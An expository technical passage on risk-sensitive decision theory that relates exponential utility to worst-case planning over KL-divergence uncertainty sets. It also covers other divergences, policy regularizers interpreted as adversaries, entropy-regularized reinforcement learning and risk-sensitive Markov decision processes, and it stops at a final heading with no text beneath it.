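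Additivity causes a related problem. A colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson refused an even bet to lose $100 or gain $200. If that bet has a negative certainty equivalent under exponential utility, a hundred independent plays have a certainty equivalent a hundred times as negative, so the agent must refuse them too. Yet a hundred plays have an expected gain of $5,000 and, by Rabin's figures, only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money.

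Lowering κ makes the agent's choices plausible at large stakes but not at small ones. An agent that will risk losing $10,000 on an even bet for a large enough prize must have a κ below 0.00007 per dollar. With κ at that limit, it values an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110 at $4.62, just below the mean of $5, so it accepts a bet that many people refuse.

Rabin proves that the problem extends to every increasing, concave utility function. Anyone who maximizes expected utility and refuses the $100/$110 bet at every level of wealth must also refuse an even bet to lose $1,000 or gain any sum. One possible reply is that people do not refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, although Rabin obtains similarly extreme results when people refuse it only over a limited range of wealth. This reply does not work for exponential utility, because wealth does not affect choices under it.

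*Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) reports another reply, from Cox and Sadiraj, that the problem arises only if utility depends on total wealth rather than income. This doesn't help exponential utility with a fixed κ either, because wealth and income differ by a constant, and adding a constant to every outcome doesn't change any choice under this utility.

Rabin's own explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses from the status quo more heavily than gains. A loss-averse person can refuse one of Samuelson's bets and accept a hundred together. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2006) shows that similar arguments apply to many of the alternatives to expected utility, so giving up expected utility doesn't avoid the problem by itself.

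Economists who want risk aversion to depend on wealth usually replace the exponential with a power function. Backus, Routledge and Zin (2004), in *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists*, call such scale-invariant functions the workhorses of macroeconomics and finance. Under power utility, absolute risk aversion is a constant divided by wealth, so a person with ten times the wealth has one tenth the κ. This gives more plausible behaviour at large stakes, but at small stakes the agent is still almost indifferent to risk.

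Exponential utility therefore works best as a local approximation, with κ chosen for a particular size of payoff. Mu and colleagues defend it on these grounds for small stakes and for studies of insurance choices where the researcher cannot observe household wealth. In all these arguments, κ is a fixed feature of the agent's taste for money. If κ instead reflects how much the agent distrusts the stated probabilities, it can be close to zero for a coin toss and large for an untested investment.

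## Why exponential utility equals planning for a penalized worst case

An agent with exponential utility trusts its baseline and dislikes risk. An agent with a negative inverse temperature has no dislike of risk as such, but plans for a distorted model. The two value every gamble alike because of one identity. With U for the payoff and λ = 1/κ, it reads

−λ log E_q[exp(−U/λ)] = min over p of {E_p[U] + λ KL(p‖q)}.

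The left side is the certainty equivalent of exponential utility, and the right side is the penalized worst case. Mathematicians call the identity the Gibbs variational principle or the Donsker–Varadhan formula. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) cites a 1975 paper by Donsker and Varadhan for it, while *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) traces the principle to Gibbs's work on the foundations of statistical physics.

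### Proof of the identity

Write c for the left side and p* for the tilted model. As with the free-energy objective, average the logarithm of p/p* under any model p and rearrange, now with β = −1/λ. This gives

E_p[U] + λ KL(p‖q) = c + λ KL(p‖p*).

Relative entropy is never negative, because log t ≤ t − 1 (here with t = p*/p). So the right side is at least c, and it equals c only at p = p*.

For the running gamble at λ = 0.5, the minimum is 0.119 + 0.5 × 0.328 = 0.283. A model with a 30 percent chance of winning gives 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.082 = 0.341. This exceeds the minimum by 0.058, which is λ times the relative entropy from that model to the tilted one, as in the proof.

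*Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves a version of the formula in this way, by writing the gap as a relative entropy. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) instead finds the optimum by calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to one, then checks the second derivative. The first method doesn't need the second-derivative check and also gives the exact gap for every model that isn't optimal.

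### Why the exponential and relative entropy go together

Adding a constant k to every payoff doesn't change the penalty on each model, so it raises any penalized worst case by exactly k. Only linear and exponential utilities have certainty equivalents with this property, a result that Föllmer and Knispel credit to de Finetti in *Convex Risk Measures*. For example, no choice of penalties makes maximizing the expected square root of the payoff equivalent to planning for a penalized worst case.

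The exponential also determines the penalty. Since c is at most E_p[U] + λ KL(p‖q) for every payoff function U, with equality when p is the tilted model for U, the formula also runs in reverse:

λ KL(p‖q) = max over U of {c(U) − E_p[U]}.

The penalty on a model p is the largest amount by which the agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble can exceed the gamble's expected payoff under p. Föllmer and Knispel equivalently describe it as the worst expected loss under p from any gamble the agent would accept. For example, the agent at λ = 0.5 would just accept the running gamble at a price of 0.283. If the true chance of winning is 0.119, the agent loses 0.164 on average, which is λ times the relative entropy (0.5 × 0.328). Any other penalty that produces the same values must be at least as large for every model, so relative entropy isn't a separate assumption once utility is exponential.

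### A guarantee for the true model

Dropping the last term of the identity in the proof gives an inequality that holds for every p:

E_p[U] ≥ c − λ KL(p‖q).

*Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control* (Dupuis, James and Petersen, 2000) uses the cost version of this inequality to explain why a controller that minimizes an exponential cost should tolerate modelling errors. The paper treats q as the design model and p as the true system. An engineer can compute c from the design model alone and use it to get a lower bound on the true system's average performance. This bound falls in proportion to the modelling error.

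If the gamble's true chance of winning is 0.3, the relative entropy is 0.082 nats and the floor at λ = 0.5 is 0.242, below the true average of 0.3. The floor rises to 0.298 at λ = 1 and to exactly 0.3 at λ = 1.18. An engineer who knows the size of the error, but not its direction, would pick the λ that gives the highest floor. Finding this highest floor is the same problem as finding the worst expected payoff among all models within a given relative entropy of the baseline.

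### A fixed radius instead of a penalty

Suppose the agent considers only the models p in the KL ball of radius η around q, those with KL(p‖q) ≤ η. It then values a gamble at its lowest expected payoff over the ball, with no penalty for any model inside it.

For any p in the ball and any λ, the inequality above gives E_p[U] ≥ c(λ) − λη, where c(λ) is the certainty equivalent at that λ. The worst case is therefore at least as high as the best of these floors. To see that the two are equal, look for a λ at which the tilted model has a relative entropy of exactly η. As λ falls from infinity, the tilted model moves away from the baseline and its relative entropy rises continuously from zero, so such a λ exists unless η is very large. At that λ, the tilted model lies in the ball and has an expected payoff of exactly c(λ) − λη. Hence

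min of E_p[U] over KL(p‖q) ≤ η = sup over λ > 0 of {−λ log E_q[exp(−U/λ)] − λη}.

This formula replaces a search over distributions with a search over a single number. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses it for that reason in algorithms that learn policies from samples of an imperfect model. The same formula gives the entropic value at risk when η = log(1/α).

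For the running gamble with η = 0.328, the floor is 0.052 at λ = 1, 0.119 at λ = 0.5 and 0.087 at λ = 0.25. The floor is highest at λ = 0.5, so nature picks the same model as in the penalized problem, with a winning chance of 0.119. The value drops from 0.283 to 0.119 because the penalty of 0.164 is no longer added.

### Where a penalty and a radius disagree

Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences fix λ, and their constraint preferences fix η. As QuantEcon points out, both lead to the same tilting formula. The relative entropy of the worst-case model depends on the act under evaluation when λ is fixed, while λ depends on the act when η is fixed.

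To compare the two fairly, choose a radius at which they agree on the running gamble. With η = 0.097, nature can lower the chance of winning to 0.283, so both agents value the gamble at 0.283. Their values for other gambles differ:

| Gamble | Penalty, λ = 0.5 | Ball, η = 0.097 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, even odds | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| 0 or 2, even odds | 0.337 | 0.566 |
| 100 independent tosses for 0 or 1 | 28.3 | 47.8 |

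Both agents prefer the first gamble to a sure 0.25. If all the stakes double, the agent with the ball still prefers the gamble to a sure 0.5, but the agent with the penalty takes the sure payoff. No choice of radius makes them agree at both scales. Doubling the payoffs doubles the expected payoff under every model in the ball, so an agent with a fixed radius makes the same choice at every scale. With a fixed λ, larger stakes mean that a given distortion lowers the expected payoff by more but carries the same penalty, so nature distorts more.

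The third row follows from Föllmer and Knispel's comparison for large portfolios. With a fixed penalty, the value per gamble stays at 0.283 however many independent gambles the agent combines. With a fixed radius η, the shortfall below the mean is approximately σ√(2η/n) per gamble, for n gambles that each have standard deviation σ. The shortfall shrinks because nature has to spread a fixed amount of distortion over all the tosses. With 100 tosses, each gets a hundredth of the 0.097 nats, which can lower its chance of winning only to 0.478.

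An agent with a KL ball can therefore refuse one even bet to lose $100 or gain $200, as Samuelson's colleague did, yet accept a hundred of them. An exponential-utility agent that refuses one would also refuse a hundred. With η = 0.06, the worst expected payoff is about −$1.44 for one bet and about +$4,480 for a hundred together. This result requires a single radius for the joint distribution of all the tosses. If each toss had its own ball of radius 0.06, the worst expected payoff for a hundred bets would be about −$144, and the agent would refuse them.

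The agents also differ at very small stakes. An agent with a fixed λ is almost indifferent to risk when only a cent is at stake, while one with η = 0.097 uses the same pessimistic odds for a cent as for a fortune, and accepts an even bet only if the possible gain is more than 2.53 times the possible loss. QuantEcon's graphs show this as a kink in the second agent's indifference curves at the points where its payoff is the same in both states of the world, which is where the state it fears changes.

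The kink helps with Rabin's objection that no one utility function gives sensible choices at both small and large stakes. With η = 0.0012, the agent refuses an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110 at every level of wealth, but it accepts an even bet to lose $1,000 or gain about $1,103. This works best for an agent with no other risks. If the agent already holds a large gamble, the worst-case distortion falls almost entirely on that gamble, and the agent is nearly risk-neutral about a small independent bet.

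For any single decision, the two kinds of agent can make the same choice. The best act under a fixed radius maximizes c(λ) − λη over both acts and λ, so it is also the best act for an agent whose penalty is fixed at the maximizing λ. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) expresses this link as a pair of transforms, from λ to η and back. Disagreements arise only when the same λ or η must apply to several decisions.

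### Events outside the baseline

Neither agent considers outcomes with zero probability under q. Formally, p must be absolutely continuous with respect to q, and Dupuis and colleagues stress that this requirement is "not purely technical". Suppose the true model gives a 1 percent chance to an accident that the design model excludes. If the accident costs M, the true expected cost includes 0.01M, but any cost computed from the design model is the same for every M, so it cannot bound the true cost for all M.

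The restriction matters for diffusions, the continuous random paths that economists and engineers use to model prices and noisy machines. A diffusion has a drift, its average direction, and a volatility, the size of its random movements. Suppose the true volatility is 10 percent above the baseline's. Each observed step of the path then adds 0.0097 nats of relative entropy, however short the step. A hundred steps in a day give about 1 nat, ten thousand give 97, and a continuous record gives infinitely many. An error in the drift adds only a finite amount over the day, however many steps the day is divided into. An agent that uses relative entropy over continuous paths therefore guards against errors in the drift but not in the volatility.

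Hansen and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that an agent should worry about models that are hard to tell apart from its own with limited data. Someone who could watch a path continuously would soon know its volatility. But real measurements come at intervals, and Dupuis and colleagues note that the noise coefficient is hard to estimate in many applications. They propose replacing the design model with a broader random process, so that a finite bound can cover diffusions with a range of volatilities. The protection then depends on which errors the designer included in that process.

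Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, raise the same objection to their own use of KL balls to measure financial risk. They reply that the ball can replace a wider set of models if both have nearly the same worst case. That is reasonable when an omitted model resembles one in the ball, but not when it describes a catastrophe that the models in the ball leave out.

### Collapse to the worst outcome

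A model that makes the worst outcome certain has a relative entropy of −log q(worst). Once η reaches this number, the ball contains that model, and the agent values the gamble at its worst payoff. For the running gamble, the threshold is log 2, or 0.693 nats. The value is 0.280 at η = 0.1, 0.119 at η = 0.328, 0.019 at η = 0.6, and zero from η = 0.693 onward. With a fixed penalty, the value stays above the worst payoff for every positive λ.

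After the collapse, the agent is indifferent to improvements it ought to care about. At η = 0.7, it assigns a value of zero to each of these gambles: a 50 percent chance of winning 1, a 10 percent chance of winning 1, and a 50 percent chance of winning a million. For decisions over many steps, Wang and colleagues prove that if the radius is at least −log of the smallest positive transition probability, the agent plans as if the worst possible path will happen, and increasing the radius further has no effect.

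The rarer the worst outcome, the larger the radius at which the collapse occurs. If that outcome has a probability of one in a million, the ball must have a radius of 13.8 nats to include a distribution that makes it certain. The threshold also depends on how finely the designer divides the outcomes. If a baseline gives equal weight to a thousand recorded cases, the threshold is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, even if the worst case was a freak event.

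### Losses with heavy tails

When losses have no upper limit, the worst expected loss over a KL ball may be infinite. Breuer and Csiszár show that it is finite only if E_q[exp(κL)] is finite for some positive κ, where L is the loss. This condition holds if the probability of large losses falls exponentially with their size. If it fails, every ball with a positive radius contains models with arbitrarily large expected losses.

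To see why, suppose the baseline probability that the loss exceeds s is 1/s³ for s above 1, which gives a mean loss of 1.5. Suppose nature moves a fraction ε of the probability onto losses above s, in proportion to their baseline probabilities. The KL divergence from the baseline is then at most ε log(s³) = 3ε log s nats, and the moved probability contributes at least εs to the expected loss. With a radius of η, nature can choose ε = η/(3 log s), which makes the contribution at least ηs/(3 log s). This grows without limit as s increases. Even at η = 0.01, moving 0.016 percent of the probability onto losses above a billion raises the expected loss to more than 160,000.

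If the probability of exceeding s is exp(−s) instead, the same move uses εs nats of divergence, so within a radius of η it adds little more than η to the expected loss. The worst case over the ball is therefore finite for every radius. At η = 0.01, the worst mean loss is 1.15, against a baseline mean of 1. But the penalized worst case for this distribution, like its certainty equivalent, is infinite once κ reaches 1. A finite worst case over the ball requires E_q[exp(κL)] to be finite for some positive κ, whereas a finite penalized worst case requires it to be finite at the agent's own κ = 1/λ.

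In borderline cases, the worst case is finite but no model attains it. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* rules this out for the penalty if the average of |U| exp(−U/λ) under q is also finite. For the ball, it can happen when the losses have a density proportional to exp(−s)/s³ for s above 1. The worst-case model is then a tilted one up to a radius of 0.483 nats, where κ reaches 1 and the tilting cannot go further. Beyond that radius, by Breuer and Csiszár's formula, each additional nat raises the worst expected loss by exactly 1. Moving ever smaller probabilities onto ever larger losses brings the expected loss closer to this value without attaining it.

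An agent has few observations from the far tail of its baseline, so two baselines can fit its data equally well even though one gives a finite worst case and the other an infinite one. Capping the losses makes the worst case finite, but its value then depends on the cap.

### Other measures of distance

Reversing the arguments gives the condition KL(q‖p) ≤ η. Nature can now assign probability to outcomes that the baseline excludes, but it must leave some probability on every outcome that the baseline allows. For the running gamble with η = 0.328 and no new outcomes, the value is 0.153, slightly above the 0.119 of the ordinary ball. If new outcomes are allowed, nature can move 28 percent of the probability to any of them, because moving a fraction ε produces a divergence of at most −log(1 − ε), however bad the new outcome is. Breuer and Csiszár find that this ball gives a usable worst case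 only if losses are bounded. The designer therefore has to decide what the worst conceivable outcome is, and that decision may matter more than the baseline probabilities.

The χ² divergence averages the square of p/q − 1 under the baseline. Breuer and Csiszár use half of this average. Like the ordinary KL ball, a χ² ball allows only events that are possible under the baseline, but its penalty for large increases in the probability of rare events is much larger because it uses a square instead of a logarithm. Making a one-in-a-million outcome certain requires a radius of about 500,000, compared with 13.8 nats for KL. The worst case is therefore finite whenever the losses have a finite second moment. For the losses with tail probability 1/s³, the worst expected loss at a radius of 0.01 is 1.62, whereas the KL ball's was infinite.

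For moderate radii, the worst case over the χ² ball is the mean payoff minus √(2η) standard deviations, which is 0.095 for the running gamble at η = 0.328. Replacing the ball with a χ² penalty gives the mean minus variance/(2λ), or 0.25 at λ = 0.5, the same as the mean-variance approximation to exponential utility. At κ = 10, that approximation gave the impossible value of −0.75. The χ² penalty gives 0.05 because probabilities cannot be negative, so the chance of winning can fall only to zero.

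Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. Unlike relative entropy, it requires a distance between outcomes. Nature can give probability to outcomes that have none under the baseline, provided they are close to outcomes that do. A 10 percent error in volatility, for example, is infinitely large in relative entropy but only a small displacement of the path in Wasserstein distance. The harm an error can do now depends on how steeply the payoff changes between neighbouring outcomes, rather than on how rare the outcomes are, as it did with relative entropy.

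The choice of outcomes is then critical. If the outcomes are payoffs and the distance between two outcomes is their difference in payoff, nature can lower the average payoff of any act by the full radius r. The gamble in our running example falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − r and the sure payoff from 0.4 to 0.4 − r, so the agent prefers the gamble at every radius, just as an expected-utility maximizer would.

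## Which quantity the imagined adversary distorts

In the previous section's examples, the imagined adversary distorted the probabilities of outcomes. A relative-entropy term can also apply to the agent's belief about an unknown parameter of its model, or to its policy (the probabilities with which it chooses actions). Each placement protects the agent against a different kind of error. The sign of β that introduces an adversary can also differ, because a penalty on the policy introduces one when β is positive.

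### Outcomes and parameters

Suppose two coins each decide a gamble that pays 0 or 1. The agent knows that the first coin is fair. For the second, it considers every chance of winning between 0 and 1 equally likely. It therefore expects to win half the time with either coin. If nature distorts the distribution of outcomes at β = −2, both gambles are worth 0.283.

Now suppose that nature can distort only the agent's belief about θ, a coin's chance of winning. For the fair coin, the belief allows a single value of θ, so nature has nothing to distort and the gamble is worth 0.5 at every β. For the unknown coin, nature gives more weight to low values of θ, and the gamble is worth

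−(1/2) log E[exp(−2θ)] = 0.419.

This agent prefers known odds to unknown ones, as many people do in the choices that Daniel Ellsberg devised.

The exponential now contains the expected payoff given θ, so the agent is risk-neutral when it knows the odds. By Jensen's inequality, this agent values a gamble at least as highly as one for whom nature distorts the outcomes at the same β. The two values are equal if θ determines the outcome, for example if the agent thinks the unknown coin either always wins or always loses.

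Evidence also affects the two agents differently. After 50 wins in 100 tosses of the unknown coin, the agent's belief is concentrated near θ = 0.5. The gamble is then worth 0.498 if nature distorts the belief, but still only 0.283 if nature distorts the outcomes, and more tosses with the same proportion of wins would not change the second value.

As with outcomes, nature cannot use parameter values that the baseline excludes. An agent that is sure that θ is either 0.4 or 0.6 values the gamble at 0.4 or more at every β, even if the true chance of winning is 0.1.

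### A planner with two inverse temperatures

Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, combine a term on the belief with a term on the policy. The policy term has a positive inverse temperature α, which represents how much the agent can deliberate. The belief term has an inverse temperature β of either sign. With θ now standing for the unknown transition probabilities, the value of taking action a in state s is

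V(s,a) = (1/β) log E_μ[exp(β E_θ[R + γF(s′)])],

and the value of the state is

F(s) = (1/α) log Σ ρ(a|s) exp(αV(s,a)).

Here μ is the agent's belief about θ, ρ is its default policy, R is the reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. For each possible θ, the agent averages the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It then tilts its belief towards models with high averages if β is positive, or low ones if β is negative. Finally, it tilts its default policy towards actions with high values.

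These formulas generalize the Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. When α is infinite, the agent becomes a Bayesian planner that averages over its belief as β approaches zero, and a robust planner that assumes the worst model its belief allows as β approaches minus infinity. If the belief puts all its weight on the true θ, β has no effect and the agent solves the ordinary Bellman equation.

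The planner finds the solution by starting with a value of zero for every state and applying the formulas repeatedly. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that this converges to a unique solution for either sign of β, and that each pass multiplies the largest possible error by γ. For rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, 66 passes are enough to bring every value within 0.01 of the solution.

The value F(s′) does not depend on what the agent might learn before it reaches s′. So even at β = 0, the planner uses its current average transition probabilities and places no value on gathering information. It learns only by updating its belief after an observation and then replanning.

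Grau-Moya and colleagues illustrate the planner in a grid world. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, loses 1 for falling into a hole, and loses 0.01 for an ordinary step. The goal and the holes return it to the start. The grid contains "chance tiles", which push the agent onto a neighbouring tile with probabilities it does not know.

In the first experiment, the agent's belief about the chance tiles stayed uniform. Grau-Moya and colleagues set α to 3 or 11 and β to −400 or +400. These values of β are close to the worst-case and best-case limits, since the unknown coin would be worth only 0.015 at β = −400. The pessimistic agents took an upper route that avoided the chance tiles, while the optimistic agents took a lower route across them. With α = 3, the agents moved too randomly to be safe in narrow corridors, so they used wide ones. With α = 11, they took the shorter, narrow corridors.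 The experiment clearly separates the effects of the two parameters, but it uses a map built for that purpose and does not measure how often pessimism would help.

In the second experiment, the agent updated its belief each time it entered a chance tile, over 300 steps. Lower values of α led it to collect more data, but its random moves reduced its reward in the long run. Higher values of β made it explore more without this lasting loss, although they could make it persist with bad policies early on. Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that β does not affect performance once the data have removed the uncertainty about the model.

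This experiment used only positive values of β (0.2, 5 and 20). A pessimistic agent may never collect the data that could change its belief. Suppose that it can repeatedly choose between the unknown coin and a sure 0.45, and that the coin's true chance of winning is 0.9. A Bayesian agent values the coin at 0.5, tries it, and soon discovers how good it is. At β = −2, the agent values the coin at 0.419 and takes the sure payoff. It therefore never observes the coin, so its belief and choice never change.

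### An adversary behind the policy penalty

Write r(a) for the reward of action a, π for the policy and π₀ for the default policy. The original free-energy objective, applied to the agent's own actions, is then

E_π[r] − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀), with β > 0.

Similar penalties are common in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, and developers use one when they fine-tune language models.

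The adversary comes from the reversed formula in the previous section, which expressed relative entropy as a maximum over payoff functions. Let Δr(a) be the amount that an adversary subtracts from the reward of action a. The agent's objective then equals

min over Δr of {E_π[r − Δr] + (1/β) log E_π₀[exp(βΔr)]}.

The second term penalizes the adversary for reducing rewards. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee derive a version in which this penalty is E_π₀[exp(βΔr)], without the logarithm or the factor 1/β. Their version leads to the same policy, but its perturbations are lower than those below by (log β)/β for every action, which is zero at β = 1.

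Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, replace the adversary's penalty with a limit. The adversary may choose any perturbation that satisfies

E_π₀[exp(βΔr)] ≤ 1

at every state. The perturbation that does the most harm to a policy π is

Δr(a) = (1/β) log[π(a)/π₀(a)].

The adversary lowers the reward of actions the agent takes more often than the default policy does, and raises the reward of those it takes less often.

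Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, the default policy is uniform, and β = 1. Exponential tilting gives the policy (0.731, 0.269), and the adversary's worst perturbation is (0.380, −0.620). Subtracting this perturbation from the rewards lowers the first from 1 to 0.620 and raises the second from 0 to 0.620, so the agent is indifferent between the actions. Ortega and Lee point out that this indifference is a defining property of a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The agent's expected modified reward is 0.620, the same as its free-energy value.

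Other policies do worse against their own worst perturbations. If the agent always takes the first action, the adversary can reduce its reward by almost log 2, or 0.693, by making the reward for the unused action very large. This leaves the agent with about 0.307. If the agent follows the default policy, the adversary cannot reduce its expected reward, but that reward is only 0.5. The best policy takes the better action more often than the default policy does, while still randomizing enough to limit the adversary.

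Any perturbation within the limit gives the guarantee

E_π[r − Δr] ≥ E_π[r] − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀).

For example, if the adversary reduces the first reward by 0.5, the limit forces it to raise the second by at least 1.046. The agent's expected reward is then at least 0.647, above the floor of 0.620. Over many steps, the corresponding guarantee applies to the total discounted reward, as long as the transition probabilities stay the same.

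The guarantee is limited because the adversary must raise some rewards in return for reducing others. If the true reward of the first action is 0.8 instead of 1 and the second is still 0, the agent's expected reward is 0.585, which is below the floor, but this perturbation lies outside the limit. In general, Jensen's inequality implies that no allowed perturbation can reduce the expected reward of the default policy. The guarantee therefore protects the agent against rewards that exaggerate the benefit of departing from the default, but not against a general fall in rewards.

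A smaller β (a heavier penalty) allows a larger set of perturbations. At β = 0.1, the adversary can reduce the first reward by 0.5 if it raises the second by only 0.526. But the policy is then close to uniform, and its guaranteed floor over this wider range of rewards falls to 0.512.

In a problem with many steps, the adversary makes the agent indifferent between the actions at every state. For the best policy, the perturbation equals the action's advantage, which is the action's long-run value minus the state's value. Brekelmans and colleagues show this in a grid world where the agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary reduces the reward for moving towards it and raises the rewards for moving towards the water. They calculate these perturbations from trained policies and check that each one makes the agent indifferent at every state.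 This confirms the theory but does not test how policies perform when rewards change in ordinary ways.

### The disagreement over entropy regularization

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms reward the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), instead of penalizing its divergence from a default. For n actions and a uniform default, the two objectives differ only by the constant (log n)/β, so they lead to the same policy. But the constant changes which rewards the guarantee covers.

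Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, relate the entropy objective to a worst case over modified rewards. For a single decision, the limit on the adversary becomes

Σ exp(βΔr(a)) ≤ 1.

With entropy regularization, the constraint on the adversary uses a sum over actions, whereas the KL version uses an average. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, the entropy objective is 1.313 and the worst perturbation is (−0.313, −1.313). Subtracting this perturbation raises both rewards to 1.313. The adversary cannot leave the original rewards unchanged, because with no perturbation the sum is 2, which exceeds the limit of 1.

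Brekelmans and colleagues object that, on this account, an entropy-regularized policy is robust only to increases in reward. They also criticize an appendix in which, they say, Eysenbach and Levine conclude that stronger entropy regularization can make a policy less robust. The sum does have this effect, since an adversary that changes both rewards by the same amount must raise them by at least 0.693 at β = 1 and 6.93 at β = 0.1. If the average replaces the sum, the adversary's set grows as β falls and always contains the original rewards.

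For any given β, the two guarantees are equivalent. Subtracting 0.693 from every modified reward and from the floor of 1.313 turns the entropy version of the example into the KL version, with its floor of 0.620. Eysenbach and Levine's theorem allows for this constant, because it only requires the logarithm of the sum to be at most some budget ε. They state that the worst case equals the entropy objective for some positive ε, but their lemma implies that it equals the objective minus ε, so the equality holds only at ε = 0. Setting ε to log 2 gives the KL version. The two papers therefore differ in how they describe the protection, but not in which policy is best. Brekelmans and colleagues' description is more useful for comparing different strengths of regularization, because the original rewards belong to the set at every strength.

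Eysenbach and Levine also tested policies on four simulated control tasks with adversarial rewards, and only the entropy-regularized policy did well. However, they used the worst-case reward r − log π, whose expected value is the entropy objective at β = 1. Only one of the methods had been maximizing that objective, so the test gives little independent evidence of robustness.

### Errors in the transition probabilities

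A penalty on the policy does not by itself make an agent cautious about its model. Suppose the agent chooses between the running gamble and a sure 0.4, with a uniform default and β = 1 on its policy. The gamble has the higher mean, so the agent takes it with probability 0.525. If the true chance of winning is 0.119, the agent's expected payoff is 0.25. An agent that maximizes over its own actions and has β = −2 on the outcomes would take the sure 0.4.

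Eysenbach and Levine prove a guarantee for changed transition probabilities, but only for an agent trained on a different reward. For a task with T steps and positive rewards, the new reward is (1/T) log r plus the entropy of the next state. The logarithm penalizes low rewards heavily, much as a concave utility function does. The entropy term favours states where the next step is already unpredictable, which Eysenbach and Levine expect to be harder for an adversary to exploit. The designer needs to know how random the transitions are to calculate this term, unless the randomness is the same everywhere. The guarantee covers a set of models that differs from a KL ball, and they acknowledge that the method may not be robust over KL balls.

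Knowing that an entropy-regularized policy solves some robust problem is not enough. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of reward functions, there is a single reward for which entropy regularization gives a policy with the best worst-case performance over the set. The proof defines this reward as log π*, where π* is the robust policy, so finding the reward requires solving the robust problem first.

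Entropy regularization nevertheless helped against some physical changes in Eysenbach and Levine's simulations. In one task, a robot arm pushed a puck to a goal, and they added an obstacle after training. The ordinary policy always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the entropy-regularized policy used many routes and often got past it. In another task, the arm inserted a peg into a hole, and they searched for the worst hole position for each policy. Both policies succeeded when the hole moved slightly, only the entropy-regularized one did when it moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither did beyond that. When they moved the puck partway through the pushing task, only the policy with the largest entropy weight handled the larger displacements.

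In the obstacle task, the agent was protected because it had learned several solutions, some of which still worked. A cautious planner would instead choose a single route that is safe under the distortions it considers. Knowing several routes doesn't help if a change in the environment blocks all of them, or if the agent cannot tolerate one failed attempt.

| Where the term applies | Sign | Who moves | What is protected |
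|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of outcomes | Negative | Nature makes bad outcomes more likely | Expected payoff when outcome probabilities are wrong; the agent also avoids risk at known odds |
| Belief about parameters | Negative | Nature makes bad models more likely | Expected payoff when the belief is wrong; caution fades with data |
| Belief about parameters | Positive | Nature makes good models more likely | Nothing; the agent explores more |
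| Agent's policy | Positive | An adversary reduces the rewards of favoured actions and raises others | Expected reward when the benefit of departing from the default is exaggerated |

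## Risk sensitivity over many steps, and the effect of discounting

In a Markov decision process, each action affects both the current reward and the probabilities of the next state. The agent looks for the policy that makes its total reward as good as possible.

### The exponential Bellman recursion

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, took "good" to mean a high certainty equivalent under exponential utility. Their method works because the exponential turns a sum of rewards into a product. Let R be the total reward from state s onward, r the current reward and R′ the rest, so that exp(−κR) = exp(−κr) exp(−κR′). Averaging over everything that follows the next state s′, and then over s′ itself, gives

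E[exp(−κR)] = exp(−κr) Σ q(s′|s,a) E[exp(−κR′) | s′].

If V(s′) is the certainty equivalent of R′ starting from s′, the last expectation is exp(−κV(s′)). Taking logarithms, dividing by −κ and choosing the best action gives the recursion:

V(s) = max over a of {r(s,a) − (1/κ) log Σ q(s′|s,a) exp(−κV(s′))}.

The second term is the certainty equivalent of a one-step gamble over next states, so the Gibbs variational principle applies to it:

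V(s) = max over a, min over p of {r(s,a) + Σ p(s′)V(s′) + λ KL(p‖q(·|s,a))}.

At each step, nature distorts only the next transition, at a penalty of λ per nat of relative entropy. Relative entropy adds up along a path, so the expected sum of these penalties is λ times the relative entropy between the distorted and baseline distributions over whole paths. Nature can therefore do exactly as much harm by distorting one transition at a time as by distorting the entire future at the outset.

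Suppose a coin flip sends the agent either to a dead end worth 0 or to a state where it can choose between the running gamble and a sure 0.4. At κ = 2 the agent takes the 0.4, so the second state is worth 0.4. Nature lowers the chance of reaching it from 0.5 to 0.310, a KL divergence of 0.074 nats. The value at the start is 0.124 + 0.5 × 0.074 = 0.161.

When the controller minimizes cost, nature maximizes expected cost minus λ times the relative entropy. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* print the equation with both players minimizing, which would describe a controller that expects nature to help lower its costs.

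Howard and Matheson used dynamic programming to solve problems of finite duration. When the duration is infinite, an undiscounted total usually has no limit, so they maximized the certainty equivalent gained per step. They did this by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

The recursion gives the best policy for one κ at a time, and a designer may not know which κ to use. Marthe and colleagues prove that in a finite problem without discounting, the best policy changes at only finitely many values of κ. Their algorithm finds these values and the best policies between them. If the rewards and transitions are drawn at random, each change almost certainly alters the action at only one state and date.

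They use the resulting list of policies to approximate other goals, such as a low probability of ending below a threshold T. The approximation relies on Chernoff's bound, Pr(R ≤ T) ≤ exp(κT) E[exp(−κR)] for every positive κ. For a hundred tosses of the fair coin and a threshold of 30 wins, the bound is tightest at κ = 0.85, where it gives 0.00027. The true probability is about 0.00004, so the bound is about seven times too high even in this easy case.

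### What discounting breaks

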